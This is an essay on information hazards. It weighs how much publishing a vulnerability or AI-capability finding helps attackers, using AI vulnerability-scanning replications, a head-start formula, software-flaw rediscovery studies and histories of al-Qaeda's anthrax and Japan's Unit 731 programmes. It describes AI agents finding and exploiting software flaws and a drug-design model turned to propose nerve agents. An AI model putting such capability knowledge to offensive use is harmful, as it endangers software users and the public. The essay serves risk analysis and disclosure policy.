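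Scanning one file cost less than $30. For someone who already has the right file, a pointer to the right function therefore saves less than $30, plus the work of reading what the agents reported about the other pieces of the file. Vidoc's write-up does not give the number of those other reports, so that work is hard to estimate.

AISLE tried a cruder method, which Fort presents in *System Over Model*. A scanner sends every file in a program to a cheap model, then has the model review its own findings several times. Six models each scanned the file with the FreeBSD flaw three times, and they found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. They correctly did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18 runs. The scanner's prompts include worked examples of common memory errors, and the FreeBSD flaw is one of those errors. Fort reports no result for the OpenBSD flaw.

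Fort's team then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel for ten hours. It returned hundreds of findings, and the team examined the 30 to 40 most promising. Some were real, previously unreported flaws, and a FreeBSD maintainer has confirmed one of them. That flaw and another candidate were in the same part of the system as the one Anthropic had publicised. The scanner had not been told to look there, so this may be chance, but if flaws do cluster, reporting one also helps people find others nearby. All the scans and tests together cost under $100. The team does not report whether the full scan found the known FreeBSD flaw, so it is unclear whether scanning the whole kernel would have made Anthropic's pointer unnecessary.

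Most of these reports come from companies with a commercial interest in their conclusions. AISLE argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and it builds such systems. Vidoc reaches a similar conclusion and recommends its own product in the same article. Semgrep reports that models do better when conventional software first picks out the interesting code, a result it calls "not unwelcome to Semgrep". Anthropic benefits if people think its model is exceptional. The companies published prompts, transcripts or run-by-run results, so readers can check much of the work, and their measurements conflict less than their headlines do. However, with only three or eight runs in a group, luck can affect the results a lot, and each company set its own standard for success.

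The April tests, which used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, may also be out of date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions that by June sceptics were saying GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, the April results understate what a paying customer could do two months later, although a benchmark score is an imperfect guide to finding unknown flaws. Repeating the tests on newer models would not settle the matter, because a model trained after the announcement may have read about these flaws. Carlini and colleagues moved to unknown flaws partly because a model may succeed on a published one from memory.

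### Knowing that the flaw is real

Even if inexpensive software can find the right function, outsiders also learn from publication that the function is vulnerable. A small model's report may not establish this. When a reader named Chase Brower gave one of AISLE's small models the repaired FreeBSD function, the model still reported a vulnerability.

Fort accepted the criticism and repeated the test on more models. The models reported the flaw in every run on the flawed function. On the repaired function, they correctly reported no flaw in only 6 of 19 runs. GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times and Qwen3 32B two times out of three, while Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b raised a false alarm every time.

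The models always reported a flaw when there was one, but they also reported one in 13 of 19 runs when there wasn't, which makes "eight out of eight" less informative. A report from one of them was only about 1.5 times as likely if the flaw existed as if it didn't. If someone scanning an unfamiliar kernel believes that one function in a hundred has a serious flaw, such a report should raise his estimate to about one and a half in a hundred, which hardly helps him. Someone who has read Anthropic's post already knows that the function was flawed, so he can take the same answer as correct.

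The repaired function may be an unusually hard test because it differs from the flawed one by little more than an added check, so ordinary code might set off fewer false alarms. AISLE's scanner also did much better than the models alone, because it reviewed its own findings.

In an outside test, that scanner's review step passed many false findings and left out the known flaw. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner with two open-weight models on the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, about 50 files. After an hour with Google's Gemma 4 31B, the scanner had reduced 157 suspicions to 30 findings that it rated valid, none of which was the known flaw. The author, who teaches a course on such tools, checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, unrelated to the known flaw. The run with GPT-OSS-20b ended with 21 findings and also dropped the known flaw.

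He then tried the right file again. Gemma found the flaw in 17 runs out of 17, so its first failure had been bad luck. With GPT-OSS-20b, the finding survived the review in 11 of 14 further attempts. All of this cost about $12.

He went back because he knew that the flaw was there. An attacker who had never heard of it would have had thirty findings, nearly all wrong, and nothing to indicate that the valuable one was missing. Such an attacker would have had no particular reason to repeat the scan, and each repetition would have produced another long list to read. When runs are this cheap, a pointer mainly saves reading rather than money, and it keeps the attacker from giving up too soon.

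Better software also does some of this work. When clearbluejar added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, Gemma's findings fell from 30 to 5 and the other model's from 21 to 4. When he submitted the known flaw separately, it passed this check in all five trials.

For many flaws, running the program to see whether it crashes is a more decisive check. In an August 2026 post on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, Niels Provos described IronCurtain, a program he built around this idea. A coordinating agent sends out specialised agents and keeps a written journal of what they have tried. The agents identify suspected flaws by reading code and confirm them by running it.

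Provos tested an early version on the OpenBSD flaw, which was in code he had added himself in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw from the code but never ran anything, so its report contained no proof. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it crashed a live machine. Because he already knew the program, the code and the answer, this part of his work is little evidence of what an unaided search would find.

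Provos's later runs are better evidence because he chose only the program to examine. The improved software found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an eighteen-year-old flaw and built a test that confirmed it. One investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. A person still had to help in places, such as to demonstrate one flaw on a complete system, and a smaller model he tried could not operate the software.

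These runs suggest that an attacker with good search software and a capable model can find much of what a report would have told him, including confirmation that a flaw is real, as long as he isn't after one particular flaw. A published finding is worth considerably more to an attacker who pastes code into a chat window, because he gets a plausible answer but has no way to check it.

### Pointers to things other than code

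All of these experiments tested the effect of pointers to flaws in programs. A capability report more often points to a model and a task, as when evaluators find that a certain model gives expert-level help with virology. None of the studies varied what a person knew about a model's abilities, so their figures do not directly apply to such reports.

Software is also unusual in ways that affect the result. A flaw has an exact location that can be given in a few words, and an agent can retry hundreds of times for a few dollars. In biology, an attempt may take weeks and use up materials, and there is no crash to confirm success, so a credible statement that a route works could help more than it helped any of the agents. But a pointer doesn't shorten any of the laboratory work. The software experiments can't show which effect is larger.

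Existing studies of people don't measure how much it helps to be told where to look either. In a typical biology uplift study, the researchers choose both the model and the task, so everyone in the model group gets the same information about where to look. To measure the effect of that information, researchers would have to give two groups access to the same twenty models and tell only one group which model had scored highest, and on what task.

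## Which attackers learn something from a finding that others could rediscover

People who publish dangerous findings often argue that anyone could have found the same thing, so publication adds nothing. The argument came up in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, its text-generating model, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own copy. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), they wanted to show that holding the model back was futile because a malicious actor could easily do the same.

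The students showed that two people with their skills and resources could rebuild GPT-2. Publication adds nothing only if every attacker who could use a finding would also think to look for it, be able to make it, and do so before it stops being useful. If an attacker could run the decisive test in ten minutes but would not have thought of it for three years, a report saves him three years.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication, by discovering it independently, hearing about it from other attackers, or reading about it in someone else's publication. In the GPT-2 debate, some people pointed out that governments running disinformation campaigns might employ researchers who could do the work unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this, but they object to judging publication by its effect on the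 most capable wrongdoers, because the risk also depends on the many who have less talent and computing power.

### A few skilled attackers or many unskilled ones

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that whether to share an easily discovered finding depends on which adversaries the publisher expects. If there are a few highly sophisticated ones, researchers can share the finding widely, because those adversaries probably know it already or will soon find it, and defenders may benefit from hearing about it. If there are many unsophisticated adversaries, publishing even an easy finding can be risky, because discovering it is a hurdle that many of them "would be unable to clear on their own".

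Experts can misjudge which attackers would learn from a finding because they call it easy when it is easy for them. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses a team that assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA. People familiar with synthetic biology already knew that such viruses could be assembled, since other laboratories had assembled far larger genomes. Esvelt argues that most other people would not have realized this until news articles about horsepox spelled it out. He does not show that any attacker learned from the coverage.

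Unskilled attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Lewis and colleagues note that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to an actor like a large state, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. This zone is wide when a finding is hard to make and easy to use, and narrow or empty when using it takes more skill than making it.

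How much a rediscoverable finding helps an unskilled attacker depends on what else he lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a complicated misuse project to a puzzle in which the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous to reveal. A finding that many people could rediscover is usually one of the easier pieces. In biology, where laboratory skill is a harder piece, such a finding may not get an attacker much further. But if an AI agent can carry out a software attack for him, knowing which model to use and what to ask it to do may be the only piece he lacks.

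### A formula for the head start

How much time an attacker gains depends on how long he would have taken to rediscover the finding and how long it stays useful. Suppose he would rediscover it at a constant rate of *r* per day, taking 1/*r* days on average, and that a fix makes the finding useless *T* days after publication. His head start then lasts until he would have found it himself or the fix arrives, whichever comes first.

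The probability that he would still not have found it after *t* days is e^(−*rt*). Adding up this probability over all the days until the fix (that is, integrating it from 0 to *T*) gives his expected head start:

(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

If a fix arrives after 90 days, an attacker who would have needed 30 days on average to rediscover the finding gains an expected head start of 30 × (1 − e^(−3)), or about 28.5 days. An attacker who would have needed 1,000 days gains about 86. The first attacker has a 95% chance of rediscovering the finding before the fix, and the second has a 9% chance. The table gives the expected head start in days for other cases.

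| Average time to rediscover | Fix after 30 days | Fix after 90 days | Fix after a year | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 days | 19 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 days | 26 | 59 | 97 | 100 |
| 1,000 days | 30 | 86 | 306 | 1,000 |

A quick fix mainly limits what unskilled attackers gain. If the fix takes 30 days, the 1,000-day attacker gains only about one and a half times as much as the 30-day attacker. Without a fix, he gains 33 times as much. Findings about open-weight models often have no fix. An attacker who would never have looked for the finding keeps his head start until the fix or, if there is none, until something else makes the finding useless, such as a new defence.

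The formula treats the date of the fix as given, although publication may lead a developer to release the fix sooner. It also assumes that the fix takes effect everywhere at once. If a software maintainer releases a patch before anyone publishes the flaw, *T* is zero for users who have installed it but positive for everyone else.

An attacker may also learn of the finding from someone else. If that happens at a constant rate *s*, independently of his own search, *r* + *s* replaces *r*. If there is no fix and another team would publish the same finding in 60 days on average, the 1,000-day attacker's head start falls from 1,000 days to 57, and the 30-day attacker's falls from 30 to 20. "Someone else will publish it soon" is therefore a much better defence of publishing than "anyone could find it", because the other team's report would reach unskilled attackers too.

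Shevlane and Dafoe nonetheless want researchers to leave this defence out of their decisions and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. If five teams have the same finding and each expects the others to publish, all five may publish even though each would have preferred that nobody did. Their rule makes sense for setting a common policy, but a team that knows a rival will publish the finding next week, and cannot persuade it to wait, delays its release by at most a week by staying silent.

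Skilled attackers could pass a finding on to unskilled ones by selling tools or talking about it. But they have a reason to keep it secret, since a method usually becomes less valuable as more people use it and defenders notice.

### Adding up the attackers

To estimate how much publishing a finding would help attackers, a publisher has to add up the head starts it would give everyone able to use it, weighting each by the harm that person could do per day.

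Suppose ten skilled attackers would each need 30 days on average to rediscover a finding, and all of them could use it. Suppose also that 1,000 unskilled people with bad intentions would each need 1,000 days on average, and only one in a hundred could use it. Each group then has ten people able to use the finding. If a fix arrives after 90 days, publication gives the skilled group about 285 attacker-days of earlier access and the unskilled group about 861. Without a fix, the totals are 300 and 10,000.

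A skilled attacker probably does more harm in a day than an unskilled one. If he does ten times as much, the skilled group's total with the 90-day fix rises to 2,850, and that group accounts for most of the added risk. Without a fix, the unskilled group still accounts for more, 10,000 compared with 3,000.

Unskilled attackers account for most of the added harm when the total harm they could do per day exceeds a certain fraction of what skilled attackers could do. That fraction is the skilled attacker's head start divided by the unskilled attacker's. For these two groups, it is about 64% if a fix arrives after 30 days, 33% after 90 days and 3% if there is no fix. A slower fix therefore makes it harder to justify publication on the grounds that skilled adversaries already know the finding.

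If only skilled attackers can use the finding, the "anyone could find it" argument is nearly right. So a publisher needs to know how many people could act on the finding, not just that experts could rediscover it.

### How often people found the same software flaw before AI

The rediscovery rates in these examples are invented, but researchers have measured how often two parties find the same software flaw. The two main studies date from 2017, when people were debating whether the US government should keep the flaws it finds secret for its own use or report them to the software's makers. Rediscovery mattered to that debate because keeping a flaw secret is riskier if others are likely to find it.

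Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied for the RAND Corporation more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that a private group had developed for flaws unknown to the public. They checked which of the flaws outsiders later discovered and disclosed. Outsiders had found about 40% by the end of the 14 years, but in a typical year they found only 5.76% of the flaws then in the collection, and in a typical 90-day period 0.87%. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

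In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates of rediscovery. They examined bug records from four software projects and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, but also included medium-severity flaws for OpenSSL, an encryption library.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
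|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. The first version, published that July, gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox. Some of its Chrome duplicates were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeated reports by one person.

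The two studies differ most over short periods. Herr and colleagues found that others had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months, 11 and 23 times the RAND figure for 90 days. Much of the difference probably comes from what they counted. The RAND exploits came from one group of professionals who wanted flaws that would stay secret, and Ablon and Bogart checked which of those flaws the public also found. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported by any two people, including easier ones. They also criticise the RAND data because the sample is small, outsiders can't check it, and only about 127 exploits have accurate dates.

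The RAND figures also differ from one another because they are different statistics. The 5.76% and 0.87% are medians over many periods. When few flaws become public, the periods with none pull the median down, and for 30-day periods it was zero. Ablon and Bogart's average life of 6.9 years comes from a model that assumes a constant rate of discovery, as the head-start formula does. That rate implies that about 13.5% of flaws become public in a year and 3.5% in 90 days. The yearly figure is close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, although it may include flaws that the original finders disclosed themselves. The 90-day figure is still well below theirs.

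Herr and colleagues probably undercounted rediscoveries. They could observe a second discovery only between the first report and the public release of a patch, since people have little reason to report a flaw again after that. Criminals rarely have reason to report a flaw at all. Records also omit some duplicates. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

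### What these rates imply for one attacker

Both studies counted a flaw as rediscovered if anyone else found it, so the rate for any one attacker is much lower. At a constant rate, the 20.2% figure for Android implies an average wait of about 400 days before someone else reports a given flaw. If a hundred people were searching equally hard, each would take about 40,000 days on average to find it, which is more than a century. If a fix took 90 days, publication would give each of them almost 90 extra days to exploit the flaw. Publishing a flaw that outsiders rediscover fairly often can therefore still inform nearly everyone who reads about it.

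The actual rate isn't constant, though. In Chrome, other parties had also reported 6.9% of flaws after one month and 9.5% after three, so rediscovery slowed down. Some of the slowing may be because patches ended the period of observation. It is also likely that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so several people report the easy ones quickly and the hard ones take longer. About 20% of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome, and about 30% in Firefox and Android, had two or more duplicate reports, and one flaw in the data had 11. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular finding. If two teams have already reached it independently, a third will probably reach it sooner than the average rate implies.

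Skilled attackers can also gain from a hint. Ablon and Bogart report that experienced exploit developers can find a bug after a mere hint that a particular piece of software has one. Once somebody discloses a flaw, other researchers "tend to swarm that part of code" to look for more, so security researchers are often reluctant to discuss even the type of flaw they have found. Herr and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a problem for their data, because people who follow a well-known researcher's disclosures to a promising program are not searching independently.

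The claim by Lewis and colleagues that sophisticated adversaries already know the easy findings is most plausible for findings that such attackers actively seek. It is weaker for findings that are easy to confirm but lie where nobody has looked, because a skilled attacker may be able to find any one of ten thousand flaws but can't look everywhere.

A skilled attacker may not need the reported flaw. Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable exploit for an unknown flaw in almost any target. An 80-day head start on one flaw may be worth little to him, because he would have used another in that time. But an unskilled attacker with no alternative may gain everything he needs from the same 80 days.

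### What changes when searching becomes cheap

Both datasets end by 2017, before AI agents could search for software flaws, so their rediscovery rates are probably too low for 2026. More people can now search, and many of them use the same tools. Ablon and Bogart thought that researchers using the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Herr and colleagues argued that malicious parties are more likely to be using a testing tool if it is widely available. AI models are such tools, and thousands of people can give the same model the same program and almost the same instructions.

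Anthropic had to give its agents different files to keep them off the same bugs, which is some indirect evidence that such searches overlap. The April 2026 replications do not count as independent rediscovery, because the companies knew where to look. To find out how much AI has raised the rates, researchers would have to repeat the count by Herr and colleagues on recent bug reports, record which finders had used AI, and identify reports by different people who had run the same scan.

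The head-start formula gives the effect of a higher rate. The table assumes that a fix arrives after 90 days and that AI speeds up every attacker's search by the same factor.

| Speed of search | Head start if he once needed 30 days | Head start if he once needed 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 28 days | 86 days |
| 2 times faster | 15 days | 82 days |
| 10 times faster | 3 days | 59 days |
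| 100 times faster | 0.3 days | 10 days |

Doubling the search speed halves the skilled attacker's head start but barely changes the unskilled attacker's. The unskilled attacker would need 500 days instead of 1,000 and would still probably not finish before the fix, so the timing of the fix would still mostly determine his head start. His head start falls substantially only when searching becomes much faster. Without a fix, both head starts halve, the skilled attacker's from 30 days to 15 and the unskilled attacker's from 1,000 to 500. The unskilled attacker loses far more days, but his head start is still 33 times as long.

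Skilled attackers may also speed up sooner, since they can build good search software and recognise a correct result. But a model could instead help beginners more, because it can replace expertise that only they lack. Suppose it makes the unskilled attacker 30 times faster and the skilled one only three times faster. If the fix takes 90 days, the unskilled attacker still gains about 31 days from publication and the skilled one about ten, so the gap between them narrows a lot but doesn't close.

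AI models that speed up searching may also increase the number of people who can use a finding, because the same models can help with the attack itself. Publication can then save each attacker less time but save attackers as a group more. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 unskilled people could use the finding, and with a 90-day fix they gained 861 attacker-days in total. If AI made their searches ten times faster and raised the number who could use the finding to 50, each would gain only 59 days, but the total would rise to about 2,970.

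Faster testing may not help an attacker rediscover a model's capability much sooner. If a test takes ten minutes, nearly all the delay comes before he thinks of trying that model on that task, and making the test ten times faster saves him only nine minutes. The delay gets much shorter only if he can ask an agent to look for any workable route and let it choose which models and tasks to try.

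## Cases in which public warnings drew attackers to a method

Attackers rarely record where they got an idea, so there is little direct evidence that a public warning ever led anyone to a method. Blaming a warning requires showing that the attacker noticed it, turned to the method because of it, and would not have found the method soon anyway. Whether the attacker then harmed anyone is a separate question. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme comes closest to meeting this standard, because one of the group's leaders said what had prompted it.

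### Al-Qaeda and anthrax

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he was reading on biological and chemical weapons. Al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons, he wrote, only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that people could make them easily from available materials. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found documents from al-Qaeda's weapons programme on two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller claimed the computers came from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009).

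Zawahiri's remark is unusually good evidence because he was writing privately to a colleague, with no reason to frighten or mock Americans, and because the programme began the following month. Still, it is one remark, he wanted his colleague to take up a project, and people are often wrong about where they got an idea.

Zawahiri didn't name the warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna think one possible source was William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, instead traces al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. If Tenet is right,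 attention still played a part, but it came from worldwide news coverage of an attack that officials could not have kept quiet.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Al-Qaeda's formal structure includes a committee for weapons of mass destruction |
| 1990s | The group pays $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan |
| March 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo attacks the Tokyo subway |
| November 1997 | Cohen shows the bag of sugar on television |
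| 1998 | Bin Laden calls acquiring such weapons a religious duty |
| April 1999 | Zawahiri writes to Atif |
| May 1999 | The biological and chemical programme begins |
| October 2001 | The invasion forces the group to abandon its laboratory |

The first two rows make it unlikely that American warnings created the wish for weapons of this kind. The uranium purchase described in Harmouch's *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (2025) shows that the group was already spending heavily on one. But the warnings could have made biology a higher priority. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* offers frustration with a stalled nuclear programme as one possible reason for starting a biological one. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's work on the question after the September 11 attacks, also thinks the leaders probably saw anthrax as another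 way to get the effect of a nuclear bomb (*Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, 2010). Both explanations could be true, because frustration would explain why Zawahiri wanted an alternative and the attention drawn by the warnings would explain why he considered germs.

His remark also shows that he had learned from the warnings that these weapons were supposed to be easy to make. In terms of the search model, he heard where to look and also that a search would take little effort and probably succeed. The claim about effort and success was wrong, at least for al-Qaeda.

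The starting budget was $2,000 to $4,000, less than 0.3% of what the group had paid for the uranium. Rauf Ahmed, the Pakistani microbiologist who did the early work, complained about the lack of money and wrote that he had been unable to get a disease-causing strain of anthrax. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree, continued the work in Kandahar until the invasion.

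Accounts conflict on how far Ahmed and Sufaat got. Pita and Gunaratna found no sign that Ahmed ever got a dangerous strain, and say only that Sufaat may have. Harmouch writes that the two men obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. These accounts could both be true if the strains were harmless, such as the vaccine strain that a facility in Kabul held. Mowatt-Larssen calls the project sophisticated, which is hard to reconcile with a budget of a few thousand dollars unless the budget grew substantially later.

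Al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack. Harmouch credits the counter-terrorism campaign after 2001. Mowatt-Larssen thinks that is one likely explanation, and suggests the leaders may also have been unwilling to settle for an attack smaller than September 11. Zawahiri called off a planned cyanide attack on the New York subway for "something better". If the invasion of Afghanistan interrupted an anthrax project that was making progress, the project's failure doesn't show that the warnings were harmless.

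Lewis and colleagues write that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme, which slightly overstates the evidence. Al-Qaeda already wanted a mass-casualty weapon, and the warnings probably led it to try biological weapons sooner than it otherwise would have, with a small budget and a mistaken idea of the difficulty. How much sooner depends on what its leaders had already learned from the Tokyo subway attack, and nobody knows what that was.

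### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

The Japanese case is less well documented, although Japan's biological weapons programme did far more harm. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues claim that the ban inspired Japan to develop biological weapons because it showed that Western powers thought them useful.

Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describe how Shiro Ishii, a microbiologist and army surgeon, lobbied his superiors in 1932 to start a biological weapons programme. Ishii had read the Japanese delegation's report on the Protocol and argued that nobody would have prohibited these weapons unless they had significant potential. He then studied what other countries were doing and concluded that Japan risked falling behind. The army agreed, and his operation later became Unit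 731, which experimented on prisoners and spread disease in China.

Grunden and Tuovinen cite several histories for the programme's later years but give no reference for the passage about the delegation's report, so a reader can't tell whether the story comes from a document of the time or a later recollection. Lewis and colleagues cite Carus's *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (2017). Carus relies where he can on historians who used primary sources, but he warns that some of the history is unknowable, partly because people deliberately destroyed records. Writers on Ishii have also repeated many unsubstantiated claims.

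The dates also leave room for doubt, since seven years passed between the Protocol and Ishii's proposal. Harris writes in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that from the mid-1920s those in power in Japan supported the researchers involved, and that experiments on people fell under official policy as early as 1930. If so, Ishii may have used the treaty to argue for something already under way.

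Japan's army could also have got the idea elsewhere. German agents had tried to infect the enemy's horses and other animals with anthrax and glanders during the First World War, and the Soviet Union began a biological weapons programme in 1925. Intelligence about a rival could also prompt a programme. According to Grunden and Tuovinen, Britain began one in 1936 in response to reports that Germany was developing such weapons, although the German programme never equalled the British one.

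The story is still plausible because it resembles Zawahiri's message. Both men cited the enemy's concern to persuade someone else. A general who can't judge the microbiology can still follow the argument that nobody bans a useless weapon. Bostrom's viral-weapons example works the same way.

Ishii also had the means to act. By Harris's figures, Japan spent the equivalent of about $90 million a year in 1998 dollars on biological warfare research with human subjects. Ishii's main complex grew to about 3,000 staff, and the attacks caused between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of casualties, mostly civilians. If the Protocol did prompt his program, it contributed to one of the worst uses of biological weapons in history. Al-Qaeda achieved little with the same idea because it had neither the money nor the skill.

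### Loud warnings and few attacks

Warnings about terrorists using weapons of mass destruction peaked in the years after September 2001. Dick Cheney, the US vice president, travelled with a biohazard suit, and the fear that Iraq might arm al-Qaeda with such weapons helped lead to the Iraq war. No wave of such attacks followed, which suggests that attention alone is not enough to cause them.

Peter Bergen reviews chemical attacks by terrorist groups in a September article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who led operations against the bombers recalled that people died from the blasts but not from the chlorine. Between 2015 and 2017, Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas, but only at low concentrations, even though it at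 one point ruled more people than live in New York City. Aum Shinrikyo had recruited scientists and received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but its attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed only 13 people.

Bergen concludes that the barriers were too high for terrorists to deploy true weapons of mass destruction. The record he compiled is also fairly good evidence against a strong version of the attention hazard, in which naming a frightening weapon is enough to bring on attacks. It is weaker evidence against milder versions, because governments were hunting the same groups while issuing the warnings, and nobody can tell how many attempts there would have been without the arrests and raids. Some groups did choose the widely discussed weapons, but they failed to make them.

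Ricin shows how attention can draw attackers to an ineffective weapon. This poison from castor beans has been famous since an assassin used it to kill the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov in London in 1978. Bergen lists would-be terrorists who pursued it in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, none of whom managed to use it. Ricin is poorly suited to killing many people, but its fame may be part of its appeal, along with how easy castor beans are to buy. An attacker who spends a year on ricin is probably less dangerous than he would have been with a gun. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to one of the government's leading biological weapons researchers, killed five.

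CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) explains why most groups keep to guns, bombs and vehicles. A failed operation can expose a network or deprive it of a safe haven, so groups prefer cheap, reliable methods. They do adopt existing technology when it suits them, and the September 11 hijackers combined two old methods in a new way. A warning about an exotic weapon is therefore probably less dangerous than a report that something cheap and already on sale works well.

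### Software flaws before and after disclosure

Attacks on software are frequent enough to count. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to find when files that exploited known flaws first appeared. Attackers had exploited 18 of the flaws before they were disclosed, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks on those flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

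The largest proportional increases arose partly because most of the early attacks reached few machines. The rise fits a pattern in which a few skilled attackers already have a finding and publication brings it to everyone else. But the study covers only flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and its data are old.

Disclosure draws attention to the program, describes the flaw, usually comes with a patch that attackers can study, and often leads somebody to publish working attack code. Bilge and Dumitraş measured the combined effect of all this, so their figures can't show how many attackers would have come if the public had learned only that a flaw existed.

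Recent figures suggest that the first attack on a software flaw often does not result from its publication. In 2025, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found the first evidence of exploitation for about 880 flaws. For about 29% of them, the evidence dated from the day the flaw appeared in the public CVE catalogue or earlier, up from about 24% in 2024. Attackers had found those flaws themselves or learned of them privately. The catalogue gained more than 40,000 entries in 2025, so the great majority of entries led to no detected attack.

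Two software flaws from 2023 nearly separate the effect of public attention from the effect of technical detail. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), a study by Charrier and Weiner for Google's security company Mandiant, describes both. The first was in a payments plugin for the website software WordPress. The plugin's maker disclosed the flaw in March, but nobody published technical details until July. Mass attacks began within two weeks of the details being published and passed a million in a single day. Attackers had known for more than three months that the plugin had a serious flaw, but most seem not to have exploited it in that time.

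The second flaw, in Fortinet's firewalls, immediately got a catchy name and wide press coverage, and demonstration code followed within days. Yet Charrier and Weiner found no confirmed exploitation until about three months after disclosure, although Fortinet had warned in June that there might have been a limited number of cases. The WordPress flaw was simple to exploit once someone had shown how, whereas the Fortinet flaw took skill even with the demonstration code. In this pair, ease of use mattered more than publicity. Two examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest that before 2024, drawing attention to a flaw was often not enough for attackers who wanted something ready to run.

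AI agents may be closing that gap. GPT-4 used public descriptions of flaws to exploit them, which is work the WordPress attackers had apparently waited for someone else to do. Mythos Preview later did similar work from Firefox patches. If an agent can work out the missing details itself, drawing attention to a flaw could have nearly the same effect as publishing instructions, and the three quiet months of 2023 would be a poor guide to the present.

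### The drug-design model that proposed poisons

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported an experiment that one of them ran at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina. The Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had prompted it. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally penalizes any that it predicts will be toxic, but for the experiment the company rewarded predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours the software produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

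The article's central idea can be stated in one sentence, and readers with similar software could have tried it the same day, so the article is a fair test of whether publishing a rediscoverable AI finding brings imitators. It got a great deal of press coverage and became a standard example in discussions of AI and weapons. No one has documented a case of an attacker copying it. None of the terrorist plots listed by CTC Sentinel, which run to 2025, involved designing a molecule.

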